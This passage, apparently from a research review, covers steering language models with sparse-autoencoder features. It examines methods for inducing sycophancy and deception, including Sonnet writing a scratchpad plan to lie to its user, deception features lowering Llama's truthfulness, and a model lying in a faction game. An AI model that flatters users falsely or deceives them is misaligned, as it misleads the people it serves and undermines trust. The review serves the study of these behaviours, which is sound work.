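SAE feature values are never negative, but a researcher can clamp a feature to a negative value. Templeton and colleagues note that this just inserts a negative multiple of the feature's decoder direction. Clamping to zero is milder and removes the feature's contribution. Adding a fixed number to the feature's value can't do that reliably. For example, subtracting 4 cancels a feature whose value is 4, but leaves a feature at 6 with a value of 2 and pushes an inactive feature to −4.

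Clamping a feature to a negative value sometimes produces the opposite of what its label describes. Clamping Sonnet's code-error feature to −5 times its maximum could make the model ignore a bug. When the prompt ended with a symbol inviting a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the bug fixed. Templeton and colleagues warn that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

Other features have less predictable effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a Gemma 2 2B feature that is active when the model disclaims being human. When they subtracted the feature's direction, the model stopped disclaiming and began to talk as a collective "we". The output was fluent by every measure they used. Talking as "we" doesn't seem to be the opposite of an AI disclaimer, so pushing a deception feature below zero may not produce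 honesty.

### Which tokens and which layer

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position, in the user's text as well as the model's. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also added their directions at every position, including the formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is. Steering the prompt changes how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. With a deception feature, for example, the model might represent the user's message as deceptive. Steering only the answer would avoid this, but the intervention would be weaker.

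Adding has a practical advantage over clamping because it can be done at any layer. Clamping needs the feature's current value, so it has to happen at the layer on which the SAE was trained, whereas a decoder direction is a vector that a researcher can add anywhere. *Where Steering Signals Come From* takes candidate directions from an SAE at one layer and injects them at several, with a separate search over strengths. Only testing can show whether a direction learned at one layer still means the same thing at another.

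### Units of strength

Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and the strength needed varied by feature. The bridge feature needed 10. Clamping an addition feature at 5 on code that multiplied 1 by 2 made Sonnet answer 3 and explain that the function returns a sum.

Interesting results usually required clamping a feature to values outside its observed range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a feature normally activates together with several related ones, and clamping it alone has to make up for their absence. Clamping a feature to around 100 times its observed maximum, in either the positive or negative direction, typically made the model break down, for example by repeating one token forever.

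Using a multiple of the maximum activation adjusts for some features naturally running higher than others. But the maximum comes from a single token, and a larger sample may contain a higher one. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of whether internal edits can correct a model's mistakes, instead clamps hazard-related features at one or two times their average over cases where the model had correctly recognized a hazard. An average varies less between samples, but these settings are low compared with those in the Sonnet work. A feature that does nothing at its average might still have an effect at five times its maximum.

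Neither unit takes account of how large the whole activation is. Many models, including Llama, rescale the activation to a standard size before each component reads it. A big push therefore crowds out whatever else the activation contained. If an activation has length $L$ and the push has length $s$, at right angles to it, the original content keeps only a fraction

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2 + s^2}}$$

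of its former size after rescaling. That is 89% when the push is half as long as the activation, 71% when they are equal, and 32% when the push is three times as long. The last case leaves later layers with a faint version of the prompt and a very loud concept.

Activation lengths differ greatly between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 19 or 20, so they tested strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A raw strength of 10 would be substantial in Llama but hardly noticeable in Qwen, so readers can infer very little about another model from the raw number alone.

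Even an average activation length can be a poor guide to how strong a push will be. Based on the average of 1,577, a push of 1,000 should have made Qwen's activations about 1.18 times as long, but the measured increase was 1.57 times. Many tokens have much shorter activations than the average, and the mean is only about 840 on the text the model writes. Relative to activation length, the same push is therefore nearly twice as strong on the answer as on the prompt.

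### An Eiffel Tower model

An attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shows how narrow the usable range can be. The experimenters chose the Eiffel Tower as the concept to amplify. Published SAEs cover seven of the model's 32 layers, and a search of the labels found Eiffel Tower features in all seven. The experimenters used the only clear one in layer 15, near the middle of the model. Its highest observed activation was 4.77. The typical length of the activation vector in this model grows roughly in line with the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15.

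They first tried strengths by hand, adding the direction. The conversions in the middle columns below follow from those two figures.

| Strength | Multiple of the maximum | Fraction of typical activation length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | Asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure; a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.7 | The first question produced repetitive gibberish; the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower |
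| Above 20 | Above 4.2 | Above 1.3 | Almost always gibberish |

The strength that ruined one answer was the one that another prompt needed. No single setting was right for both.

The experimenters then systematically tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts, still adding rather than clamping, with answers of up to 256 tokens. At low strengths the model behaved as usual. As the strength approached half the typical activation length, the tower began to appear in the answers, and the model's fluency and ability to follow instructions dropped rather abruptly. At higher strengths the tower disappeared and the output became strings such as "E E E E". The best setting was close to half the typical activation length, or about twice the feature's maximum. The curve was noisy, so this optimum is approximate, but the range of reasonable values around it was small.

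That is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which clamped the feature at five to ten times its maximum. Here, that would mean strengths of about 24 to 48, well within the range that produces gibberish. The experimenters said it was unclear how Anthropic could go so high without breaking the model.

The units may account for some of the gap. If the bridge feature's maximum were only 5% of the typical activation length in Sonnet, ten times the maximum would again be half that length. Sonnet may also tolerate a larger push. Both explanations are guesses. Sonnet's internal-conflict feature had its effect at only twice its maximum, about the same as the Eiffel Tower feature.

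### Scoring whole answers

To choose a strength, the experimenters needed a score that rewards the concept without rewarding gibberish about it. They took theirs from AxBench, in which a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The score for that answer is the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

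with $H = 0$ if any rating is zero. An ordinary average wouldn't do. An unsteered model gets about 0 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, which averages 1.33. At the best strength in the sweep the ratings were about 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0, which averages 1.08, so the ordinary average would recommend not steering at all.

The order of averaging also matters. For example, an incoherent jumble about the Eiffel Tower might be rated 2, 0 and 0, and a good answer that never mentions the tower might be rated 0, 2 and 2. Each rating averages 1 over the pair, so the harmonic mean of the averages is also 1, even though neither answer did what the experimenter wanted. Taking the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first gives both answers a score of zero.

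Something similar happened in the larger evaluation, which used 400 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The steered model's average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is about 1.0, but the average of the per-answer scores was 0.44. Any answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so at most 44% of the answers can have avoided a zero, and the rest received a zero on at least one rating. An unsteered model with a system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response scored 1.67 out of 2.

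The same problem arises when measuring a trait. If half of a model's answers are deceptive and half are coherent, the deceptive answers may all be incoherent.

Simpler measures can replace some of these ratings but not others. The share of repeated three-word sequences correlated strongly with the fluency rating (−0.9). The count of the word "Eiffel" correlated much less with the concept rating (0.45), partly because the model could refer to the tower without naming it. Keyword counts would presumably work even less well for flattery or deception, which have no single characteristic word.

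### Clamping beats adding, in one case

The experimenters then switched to clamping, keeping the strength they had found by adding. The tower appeared more often, by both the concept rating and the word count, and neither fluency nor instruction-following got worse. AxBench had found the opposite for Gemma models.

The experimenters suggested that adding may push too far on tokens where the feature is already on, which clamping prevents, or that clamping may stop the model from compensating through other features that suppress the concept. The first explanation fits the SAE formula well, because pushing beyond the best strength makes the model mention the tower less often, so a slightly weaker push could restore some of those mentions. But a weaker push should also improve fluency, and the reported gain was only in the concept. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with the formula,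 because clamping one feature leaves the contributions of all the others unchanged. Clamping also can't undo anything that later layers do in response. These results come from one feature in one model, so there is no good reason yet to prefer clamping in general.

The experimenters also got better results by changing how they sampled the text. They lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, from 1.0 to 0.5, and penalized tokens that the model had already used. This reduced repetition and improved fluency without losing the concept. AxBench leaves out this kind of penalty because it often doesn't resemble normal use. The penalty may also hide a symptom of excessive steering without fixing the cause. The highest usable strength depends partly on how the researcher samples the text, so two studies could disagree about it just because their sampling settings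 differ. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features together improved the overall score only marginally.

### Whether a stronger push means more of the trait

A higher strength doesn't always produce more of the target behavior, so a model may not be more deceptive at 4 than at 2. In the Eiffel Tower sweep, the concept disappeared into noise at the top of the range. A more troublesome possibility is that the model stays coherent but does something other than deceive.

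Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found such a case in Qwen3 1.7B. The passages that most activated one feature were disclaimers in which an AI explains that it is only an AI. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model gave a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 1,000 reduced that to zero, although the label suggests an increase. At 500, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those answers were fully coherent, so the evidence for this change in voice is less clear than the evidence for Gemma's switch to "we".

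Not every feature did this. Another Qwen feature, for humans creating art, responded steadily as the strength rose. The effect of a third, for metaphysical questions, rose and then seemed to fall because the text broke down. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent switches, because the text had already degraded by the time the style changed. Standard checks for loops and abnormal length missed much of this degradation, and detected none at settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A study that relies on those checks could easily mistake damage to the model for a change in its personality.

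Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out to disprove the idea that steering strength works like a volume control. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single steering vector that produced four different behaviors, including negative sentiment, when added to the model's activations at four different strengths. Changing only the strength could switch the model from one task to an unrelated one.

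The experiment tested a claim that Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The claim, called "intensity as scaling", is that the length of a feature's vector represents how intense the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for their own task, but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task. This goes against the related idea that a model represents two concepts together by adding their directions.

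One objection is that these vectors are artificial. They come from using gradient descent to find a direction with four effects, and it isn't very surprising that one exists in a space of thousands of dimensions. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider SAE directions or differences of averages more natural, that trained vectors steer better than either, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. Hewitt seems right about the need for a definition. But an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations that the model actually produced, and its training doesn't reward combining several behaviors in one direction, so there is some reason to expect directions with several effects to be rarer among SAE features. Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. The experiment shows that nothing in the way a language model processes activations guarantees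 linearity, and the Qwen and Gemma results suggest that the problem isn't confined to vectors built to cause it.

A researcher who clamps a deception feature therefore has to reread the answers at each strength. If the model withholds a fact at twice the maximum and tells a spy story at five times, the higher strength has not made it more deceptive, and an average over the two settings would describe neither behavior. Comparing a feature with a dense vector raises the same problem, because the two can produce different behaviors even when matched for strength.

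## Inducing flattery

To make Claude 3 Sonnet flatter its user, Templeton and colleagues clamped feature 847723, which they labelled "sycophantic praise", from their dictionary of 1 million features. The passages that activate it most sound like courtiers addressing a ruler. One is a toast to the Emperor Nero, and in another a speaker assures a master that his wisdom is beyond question.

In the test prompt, a user claimed to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asked what Claude thought of it. Without steering, Claude replied that this was a well-known idiom dating back to at least the 1800s, explained its meaning, and added that it was a good saying even if the user hadn't invented it. With the praise feature clamped at five times its maximum activation, Claude called it "your new saying", predicted that it would go down among the greatest utterances in history,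 and finished with, "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!"

The researchers picked this striking contrast as an illustration, and it comes from one prompt at one clamping strength. The steered answer also sounds a lot like the text that activates the feature. A chatbot that flatters people in practice is presumably subtler, since most users would notice flattery this obvious. A weaker clamp might produce more realistic flattery, but the published example doesn't include one.

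Templeton and colleagues found two related features in their dictionary of 34 million features. One, for sarcastic praise, is active on remarks such as telling someone that their brain is so big it sticks out of their ears. The other, which they call an empathy or "yeah, me too" feature, is active when a speaker matches what someone else has just revealed, for example by saying that they have braces too. Clamping the empathy feature might make Claude claim experiences it can't have had, which would be a different fault from praising the user. The researchers say their sycophancy features influence the output, but their worked example covers only the sycophantic praise feature.

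The features for sincere and mocking praise come from different dictionaries, so they don't show that either dictionary has separate features for the two concepts. Finding a feature for each is still encouraging, because sincere and mocking praise use many of the same words.

### Praise, agreement and silence about errors

The clamped answer to the roses claim lavishly praises the user and doesn't correct the mistaken belief that the user coined the phrase, both of which are sycophantic. It is less clear whether the answer also affirms that belief. It repeats the user's premise by saying "Your new saying", but the user had asked for an opinion of the saying, not about its origin. Asking the clamped model whether anyone had used the phrase before would have tested this better.

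Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether praise and false agreement are separate inside a model. They added dense steering vectors rather than SAE features. Their main examples were arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. A user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5. The researchers varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the answer included praise, which keeps the praise vector from picking up agreement. They then built one vector for agreeing with false claims, one for agreeing with true claims and one for praise.

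In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for true and false agreement pointed in almost the same direction in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise vector stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of true agreement and praise by at most 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and one of the agreement rates by 7.9.

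So a model can praise without agreeing, at least when researchers build the vectors for that purpose. Claude's correction may have disappeared when the praise feature was clamped because the feature represents more than praise, or because pushing it to five times its maximum disturbs other things. It seems at least as likely that the correction disappeared because it's awkward to call someone a genius for a saying while telling them that it isn't theirs. Testing the feature with a sum would avoid this problem, because "You're brilliant, and the answer is 6" makes sense.

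### Features that rise with flattery

Searching feature labels works little better for flattery than it did for deception. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched a public database of labels for "sycophantic" and kept the closest matches for three models. The matches for Qwen include "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery", but those for Llama include "tragic", "presidential" and "Democratic". Feng, Chen and colleagues tracked these features while the models reasoned but did not steer with them.

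In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for features that become steadily more active as flattery increases, ignoring labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descriptions of invented people, each followed by a multiple-choice question that the person would probably answer in a particular way. The model wrote a neutral answer, then rewrote it three times, each time more sycophantically, and three times in the opposite direction. This gave seven levels, from −3 to +3.

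For each feature $j$ in an SAE at layer 19, the researchers computed the average value $\bar{a}_j^{(\ell)}$ at each level $\ell$. They kept the feature as a sycophancy feature if

$$\bar{a}_j^{(0)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+1)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+2)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+3)}$$

and used the mirror image of this rule to find features for rejecting the user. The idea is that a feature which rises at every step is more likely to drive the behavior than one that merely differs between two sets of examples.

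However, the sycophancy ratings came close to the maximum after a single rewrite. On a scale from −10 to +10, a second model gave the neutral answers an average of 6.0 and the three successive rewrites 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. Submissive language kept increasing over the last two rewrites, so the rule may favor features for groveling over features for milder flattery. The examples fit this. Many of the selected features are most active on long strings of titles, such as a greeting to the "Dearest Supreme Being". An automatic labeller had described one of them as being about throat lozenges, but it turned out to be active on praise for words that flow like nectar.

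Bohacek and colleagues also tested whether the features merely track verbosity, politeness or a positive tone. The features seem unlikely to track verbosity, since the most flattering answers were shorter than the neutral ones, averaging 370 tokens rather than 454. To test the other traits, they had a model rate every answer on seven attributes and correlated each rating with the combined activation of the selected features. They compared these correlations with those for random sets of the same number of features.

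| Attribute of the answer | Correlation with selected features | Average for random features |
|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Failing to correct errors | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The table does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the features track sycophancy and not surface traits. The features correlate nearly as strongly with positive sentiment as with flattery, and beating random features doesn't show that they respond to anything beyond the cheerfulness that comes with flattery. The last two rows are more informative, because they show no detectable relation between the features and conforming or leaving errors uncorrected. For errors, this may be because the answers hardly varied,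 with average ratings never above 0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4. Either way, these are features for praise, and there is little reason to expect them to control false agreement.

### Clamping the features to zero

Bohacek and colleagues used these features to make the model less sycophantic. They clamped chosen features to zero, keeping the SAE's error term, and scored the answers with ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy. A judge model checks each answer for three faults: validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing uncritically. The score is the fraction of these faults present, so a lower score means less sycophancy.

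| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clamping the cascading features to zero, best variant | 0.33 |
| System prompt against sycophancy, better of two | 0.33 |
| Persona vectors | 0.43 |
| SAE features chosen by ordinary contrast, added | 0.45 |
| SAE features chosen by ordinary contrast, clamped | 0.47 |

The table gives only weak evidence that clamped features work better than persona vectors, which are dense steering vectors for character traits. Each average comes from 50 scenarios with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the gap between 0.33 for clamping and 0.43 for persona vectors is about two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. The 0.33 is also the best of five clamping variants. The other four scored between 0.42 and 0.48, about the same as persona vectors or slightly worse. The comparison also includes no average for the unsteered model, so it's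 unclear how much any of the methods helped.

The result mainly provides candidate features for inducing flattery. Setting features to zero tests only whether they contribute to sycophancy on tokens where they are already active, whereas inducing flattery would mean holding them on elsewhere, such as during a dry answer about tax law. Raising several features together could also move the activation much further than raising one. Even if clamping worked, the text that activates these features suggests the model would address people as supreme beings rather than quietly agree with them. Bohacek and colleagues deliberately studied reducing sycophancy rather than amplifying it.

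### Raising sycophancy by adding features

At least two groups have used SAE features to make models more sycophantic, both by adding directions rather than by clamping. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) suspected that models become sycophantic because training teaches them to please whoever they are talking to. They therefore looked for features that represent being in a conversation with someone, rather than features for flattery.

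To find one such feature, they gave the model the same texts with two kinds of instruction, either to respond to what the user says or to continue the text. They picked the feature whose average value differed most between the two. As a check, they edited the model's weights so that it could no longer write along that feature's direction. In most cases, this made the model worse at working out who was being addressed in a group chat.

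They then added the decoder direction at every token. They chose the strength that had the largest effect on 100 sample questions without costing more than five percentage points of accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemma 2 9B, in the version trained as an assistant, changed as follows:

| Measure | Unsteered | Random features added | Conversation feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objects | 75% | 76% | 85% |
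| Validating people whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 50 | 47 | 81 |
| Accepting those people's framing | 24 | 15 | 37 |

The last two rows give the model's rate minus the human rate, in percentage points, on posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The random-feature results use smaller samples of 100 examples, but they make it hard to attribute the large rise in validation to the size of the intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the corresponding feature raised validation from 50 to 62 but raised abandoned answers only from 72% to 75%.

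The steering that made Gemma more sycophantic also lowered its accuracy on the first answer from 71.5% to 66.6%, almost exactly the permitted limit. Sun and colleagues tested instruction-following and conversation quality only for the steering that lowered sycophancy, so the quality of the more sycophantic answers is less certain.

Adding such features to models not yet trained as assistants had almost no consistent effect on sycophancy, although those models could identify an addressee about as well as the assistant-trained ones. This supports the researchers' view that assistant training links being addressed with pleasing the person. It also means that a feature's effect can depend on later training, even if the model already represented the concept before that training.

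The effect can vary widely between tests. In another experiment on the assistant models, Sun and colleagues used the conversation feature from the untrained version of each model and asked for one-word verdicts. In Gemma, agreement with a wrong answer rose by 36 percentage points, but the tendency to tell forum posters they had done nothing wrong rose by only 8. In Llama, the increases were 0.4 and 37 points. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have judged the same intervention a success in one model and a failure in the other.

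The conversation feature is therefore fairly effective at raising sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate one kind. It increased validation, deference and acceptance of the user's framing together. The researchers didn't measure lavish praise.

*Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SAE features to improve a dense vector built from 50 pairs of multiple-choice answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A language model read the labels of the features that were more active on the sycophantic answers and judged 100 irrelevant and only 8 relevant. The researchers subtracted a weighted combination of the irrelevant features' directions from the vector and added the average direction of 12 other features whose labels seemed relevant.

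On 50 open-ended questions, a judge model rated 2% of answers as sycophantic without steering, 20% with the original vector and 34% with the refined one. Subtracting the irrelevant features alone gave 24%, and adding the relevant ones alone gave 30%, so most of the gain came from the added features. The difference between 20% and 34% is only seven answers, and the researchers tuned the steering strengths separately for each trait.

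*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) takes a similar approach. In one sample answer, a model steered with an SAE-cleaned vector agrees with a user that keeping secrets from a partner can be healthy. But the model also agrees in the control, where it is steered with an uncleaned vector, so we can't tell from this sample what the features contributed.

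Wang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that steers with selected SAE features and no dense vector. The earlier method made two of the 50 answers (4%) sycophantic. In their experiment, at least, the features were much more useful for improving a dense vector than for replacing it.

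## Inducing deception

The main demonstration of deception by clamping uses a feature that Templeton and colleagues described as representing secrecy or discreetness. It is number 268551 in Sonnet's dictionary of 1 million features. They clamped it at five times its maximum activation and let the model reason in a scratchpad before answering. In the scratchpad, Sonnet wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

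The written plan makes a simple mistake unlikely, but the evidence is one published example at one strength. The passages that activate the feature most are also more varied than the plan might suggest. They include a remark about black ops, a line about blood flowing only in the shadows, and a suggestion that someone could have given money to a synagogue under a pseudonym. Donating under a pseudonym involves concealment, but hardly the kind that worries safety researchers.

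### The word that Sonnet could not forget

Templeton and colleagues also used clamping to replace a false statement with a true one. Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word until they clamped its internal-conflict feature to twice the feature's maximum activation. The claim was false because a transformer can't forget a word on request. The word stays in the conversation, which the model uses to generate every new token.

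Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This is less surprising than the effect of the internal-conflict feature, since the passages that activate it most include one about a man in a terrible quandary.

The researchers present this as a case study in detecting and correcting deception, but the original claim may not have been deceptive. People often answer "forget I said that" with "forgotten", and nobody takes it literally. Sonnet could have learned the same convention from its training text.

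### Four things a deception feature could represent

Both examples depend on what the features represent. A feature with "deception" in its label could represent lying as a topic, a deceitful character, the intention to mislead someone, or just falsehood. Suppose a model is selling a used bicycle, knows the condition of the frame, and has to answer a buyer who asks about it. Clamping the feature should have different effects depending on what it represents:

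| What the feature represents | If the frame is cracked | If the frame is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Lying as a topic | The model admits the crack and warns about dishonest sellers | It says the frame is sound and gives the same warning |
| A deceitful character | It talks like a crooked salesman and probably denies the crack | It still talks like a crooked salesman |
| The intention to mislead | It denies the crack | It tells the truth |
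| Falsehood | It denies the crack | It claims there is a crack |

A denial of the crack is weak evidence because three of the four kinds of feature could cause that denial. The answer about the undamaged frame is more informative.

This comparison follows one that *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes for a simulated stock trader. A trader that has profited from an inside tip protects its gains by denying the trade, while one that never made the trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to it. If a model favors the false answer only when lying benefits it, that benefit probably contributes to the choice. If it favors false answers in both cases, it may simply be inaccurate.

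A single false answer could also be due to chance. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine says it will trade and hide the trade, even though it has no aim to mislead anyone. Language models also usually choose each token partly at random, so Shkolnikov recommends checking which answer had the highest score before the random choice.

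Another test is to change what the listener knows, since a model that intends to mislead has no reason to deny the crack to a buyer who has already found it. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found direct evidence that the listener's knowledge can affect whether a model prefers a deceptive answer, but also found cases where deceptive-looking behavior arose without the proposed mechanism.

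Separating a deceitful character from an intention to mislead is hardest, because a crooked salesman does intend to mislead, at least within the story. Shkolnikov compares a model in such a role to a person reading out a misleading script, where the words may deceive the listener but the scriptwriter devised the strategy. Other changes in the model's behavior can help distinguish the two. If the model has taken on a character, it should also adopt that character's manner of speaking, and perhaps other vices, even when the user only wants a lasagna recipe. An intention to mislead should not affect the recipe, but should appear in contexts unrelated to the salesman role, such as a report on whether some code passed its tests.

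Features for lying as a topic are easier to identify, sometimes without any steering. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests supposed reasoning features by inserting particular tokens into text and using a language model to help search for counterexamples. Its mathematical analysis suggests that an SAE's sparsity penalty can favor stable cues over the more varied behavior that accompanies them. Deception features seem at least as vulnerable to this problem, because a lie can use almost any words, while stories about lying keep using words like "trick" and "betray".

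### What the Sonnet examples rule out

The plan in the scratchpad makes two of the four possibilities unlikely for the secrecy feature. If the feature represented falsehood, clamping it should make Sonnet get things wrong, which wouldn't explain its plan to lie. If it represented lying as a topic, Sonnet should discuss secrets rather than plan to deceive its user. The plan is consistent with both a deceitful character and an intention to mislead. Distinguishing between them would require a case like the sound bicycle, where Sonnet has nothing to gain by lying, and the published example doesn't provide one.

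A private plan would normally be good evidence of intention, but clamping weakens that evidence. Templeton and colleagues clamp features at every token position, so a clamped feature affects the plan as well as the answer. Sonnet may have begun writing a scene about a schemer and then continued it. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of an inside tip. Once the model has written something that avoids disclosure, those words become part of its input and influence what it writes next.

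The secrecy feature may also represent none of the four. Perhaps it represents keeping something hidden, as its label suggests, and Sonnet lied because it had to hide something from the person it was talking to. In that case, clamping the feature would induce deception in some conversations and do little in those where the model has nothing to hide, such as when it is asked for the boiling point of water.

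The forgotten-word result is harder to interpret, because Sonnet made the false claim without any steering. The conflict feature may have worked by making Sonnet describe a dilemma, and the obvious dilemma was that the user wanted something impossible. Sonnet's answer shows that it still had access to the word, which was never in doubt, but doesn't show that it represented its earlier claim as false.

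Shkolnikov warns against treating a model's later answer as evidence of an earlier hidden state. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", and the model later answers that the number was 7. If the model runs without randomness until the final question and with randomness after it, repeated games can end in different numbers. The model's state before the question was identical in every game, so it can't have contained a different choice each time.

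Templeton and colleagues don't think the existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since the training text surely included many stories of people betraying each other. They add that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. They also warn that a dictionary might group fine-grained concepts about dishonesty in a misleading way, and that a feature's effects might differ from what its activating text suggests. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but later work on deception features has found some evidence of the second.

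### Truthfulness scores in Llama

Several later tests used Llama 3.3 70B with tools from Goodfire, a company that offers steering with SAE features. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found the clearest sign that features labelled as deceptive affect whether a model's statements are true. They added multiples of the features' directions instead of clamping the features. The features had labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty", and some concerned roleplay.

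The researchers tested the steered model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of the answers truthful with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. Truthfulness was higher with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 question categories the researchers could compare.

That large, consistent difference suggests that the features have something to do with falsehood. It is much weaker evidence of an intention to mislead, because a model gains nothing by repeating a misconception about, say, nutrition. Shkolnikov points out more generally that an intervention can control how truthful a model's answers are without showing that the model favors false answers because they mislead.

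Even the connection with falsehood is uncertain. The judge had to label every answer truthful or deceptive, with no category for mistaken or garbled ones. Berg and colleagues also compared the two steered conditions only with each other, not with an unsteered model or one steered with random features. The judge rated most answers deceptive even with the features turned down. It is therefore unclear whether turning them down made the model more truthful, turning them up made it less truthful, or both degraded its answers.

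Berg and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models claim to be conscious. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of 50 trials with two to four deception and roleplay features turned down together, and in 16% of 50 trials with the features turned up. They argue that if the model were pretending to be conscious, turning these features up should have made it claim consciousness more often. Because it did so less often, they suggest that the model may be pretending when it denies being conscious.

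This argument works only if the features represent the model's own insincerity. One feature's label concerns instructions to keep up a role by concealing the model's artificial nature. Turning that feature up or down might only make the model's artificial nature more or less prominent, without affecting its honesty. The sample answers are consistent with this. With the features turned up, the model described itself as a machine that maintains an "illusion of awareness" and called its own words a fabrication, which sounds more like talking about deception than lying.

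Berg and colleagues considered another explanation, that turning the features down weakens the training that teaches models to deny being conscious. Against this, they report that the same steering produced no claims of experience after three other kinds of prompt, with 20 trials of each. It also didn't make the model more willing to write violent, toxic, sexual, political or self-harm content, which such training also discourages. They accept that they can't fully rule out this explanation.

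The evidence supports the second reply when the features are turned down, since the ratings for toxicity and political bias stayed at or near the minimum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average toxicity rating rose from 1.00 with the features turned down to 2.05 with them turned up, and the average political bias rating rose from 1.35 to 1.90. Each average comes from only 20 trials, and the ratings are still low, but features that affected only honesty should not have changed them.

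### The same label in a game of lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the same model with Goodfire's tools, and one of their features had the same label as one used by Berg and colleagues, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In their game, the model kept lying about its faction whether they set this feature to −1 or +1, the two ends of the available range. Berg and colleagues had only used values between −0.6 and +0.6, so weak steering is unlikely to explain why the model kept lying.

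The two results are compatible if the feature affects general accuracy but not strategic lying. The model in the game has just read which faction it belongs to, so a feature that makes it more or less prone to popular misconceptions could easily have no effect. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, and the original version adds that the system can't tell whether it is lying. A single feature may not be enough to overcome such a forceful prompt. Shkolnikov would also distinguish an objective the prompt assigns to a role from one the model holds independently.

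The steering experiments had three exceptions, for which DeLeeuw and colleagues give no counts. Turning three features down as far as possible together occasionally prevented the lie but severely damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations led to guilt-ridden admissions that resembled public apologies. Turning a feature labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" up to its maximum made the model lie in response to prompts that didn't otherwise make it lie.

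The last exception was the only one of more than 100 features the researchers tried that could make an otherwise honest model lie. Its label describes the victims of deception rather than the deceivers, so someone searching for features that represent liars might well have missed it. But there are no counts of how often the model lied, so the effect could be rare. There is also no case in which lying has no benefit, so the feature might be causing false answers of every kind.

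DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for features that distinguished answers in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. Four of the best features concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features relate to the subject of the prompts, so clamping them would presumably make a model talk about finance, and there is little reason to expect it to make the model dishonest.

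### Concealment and unrelated features

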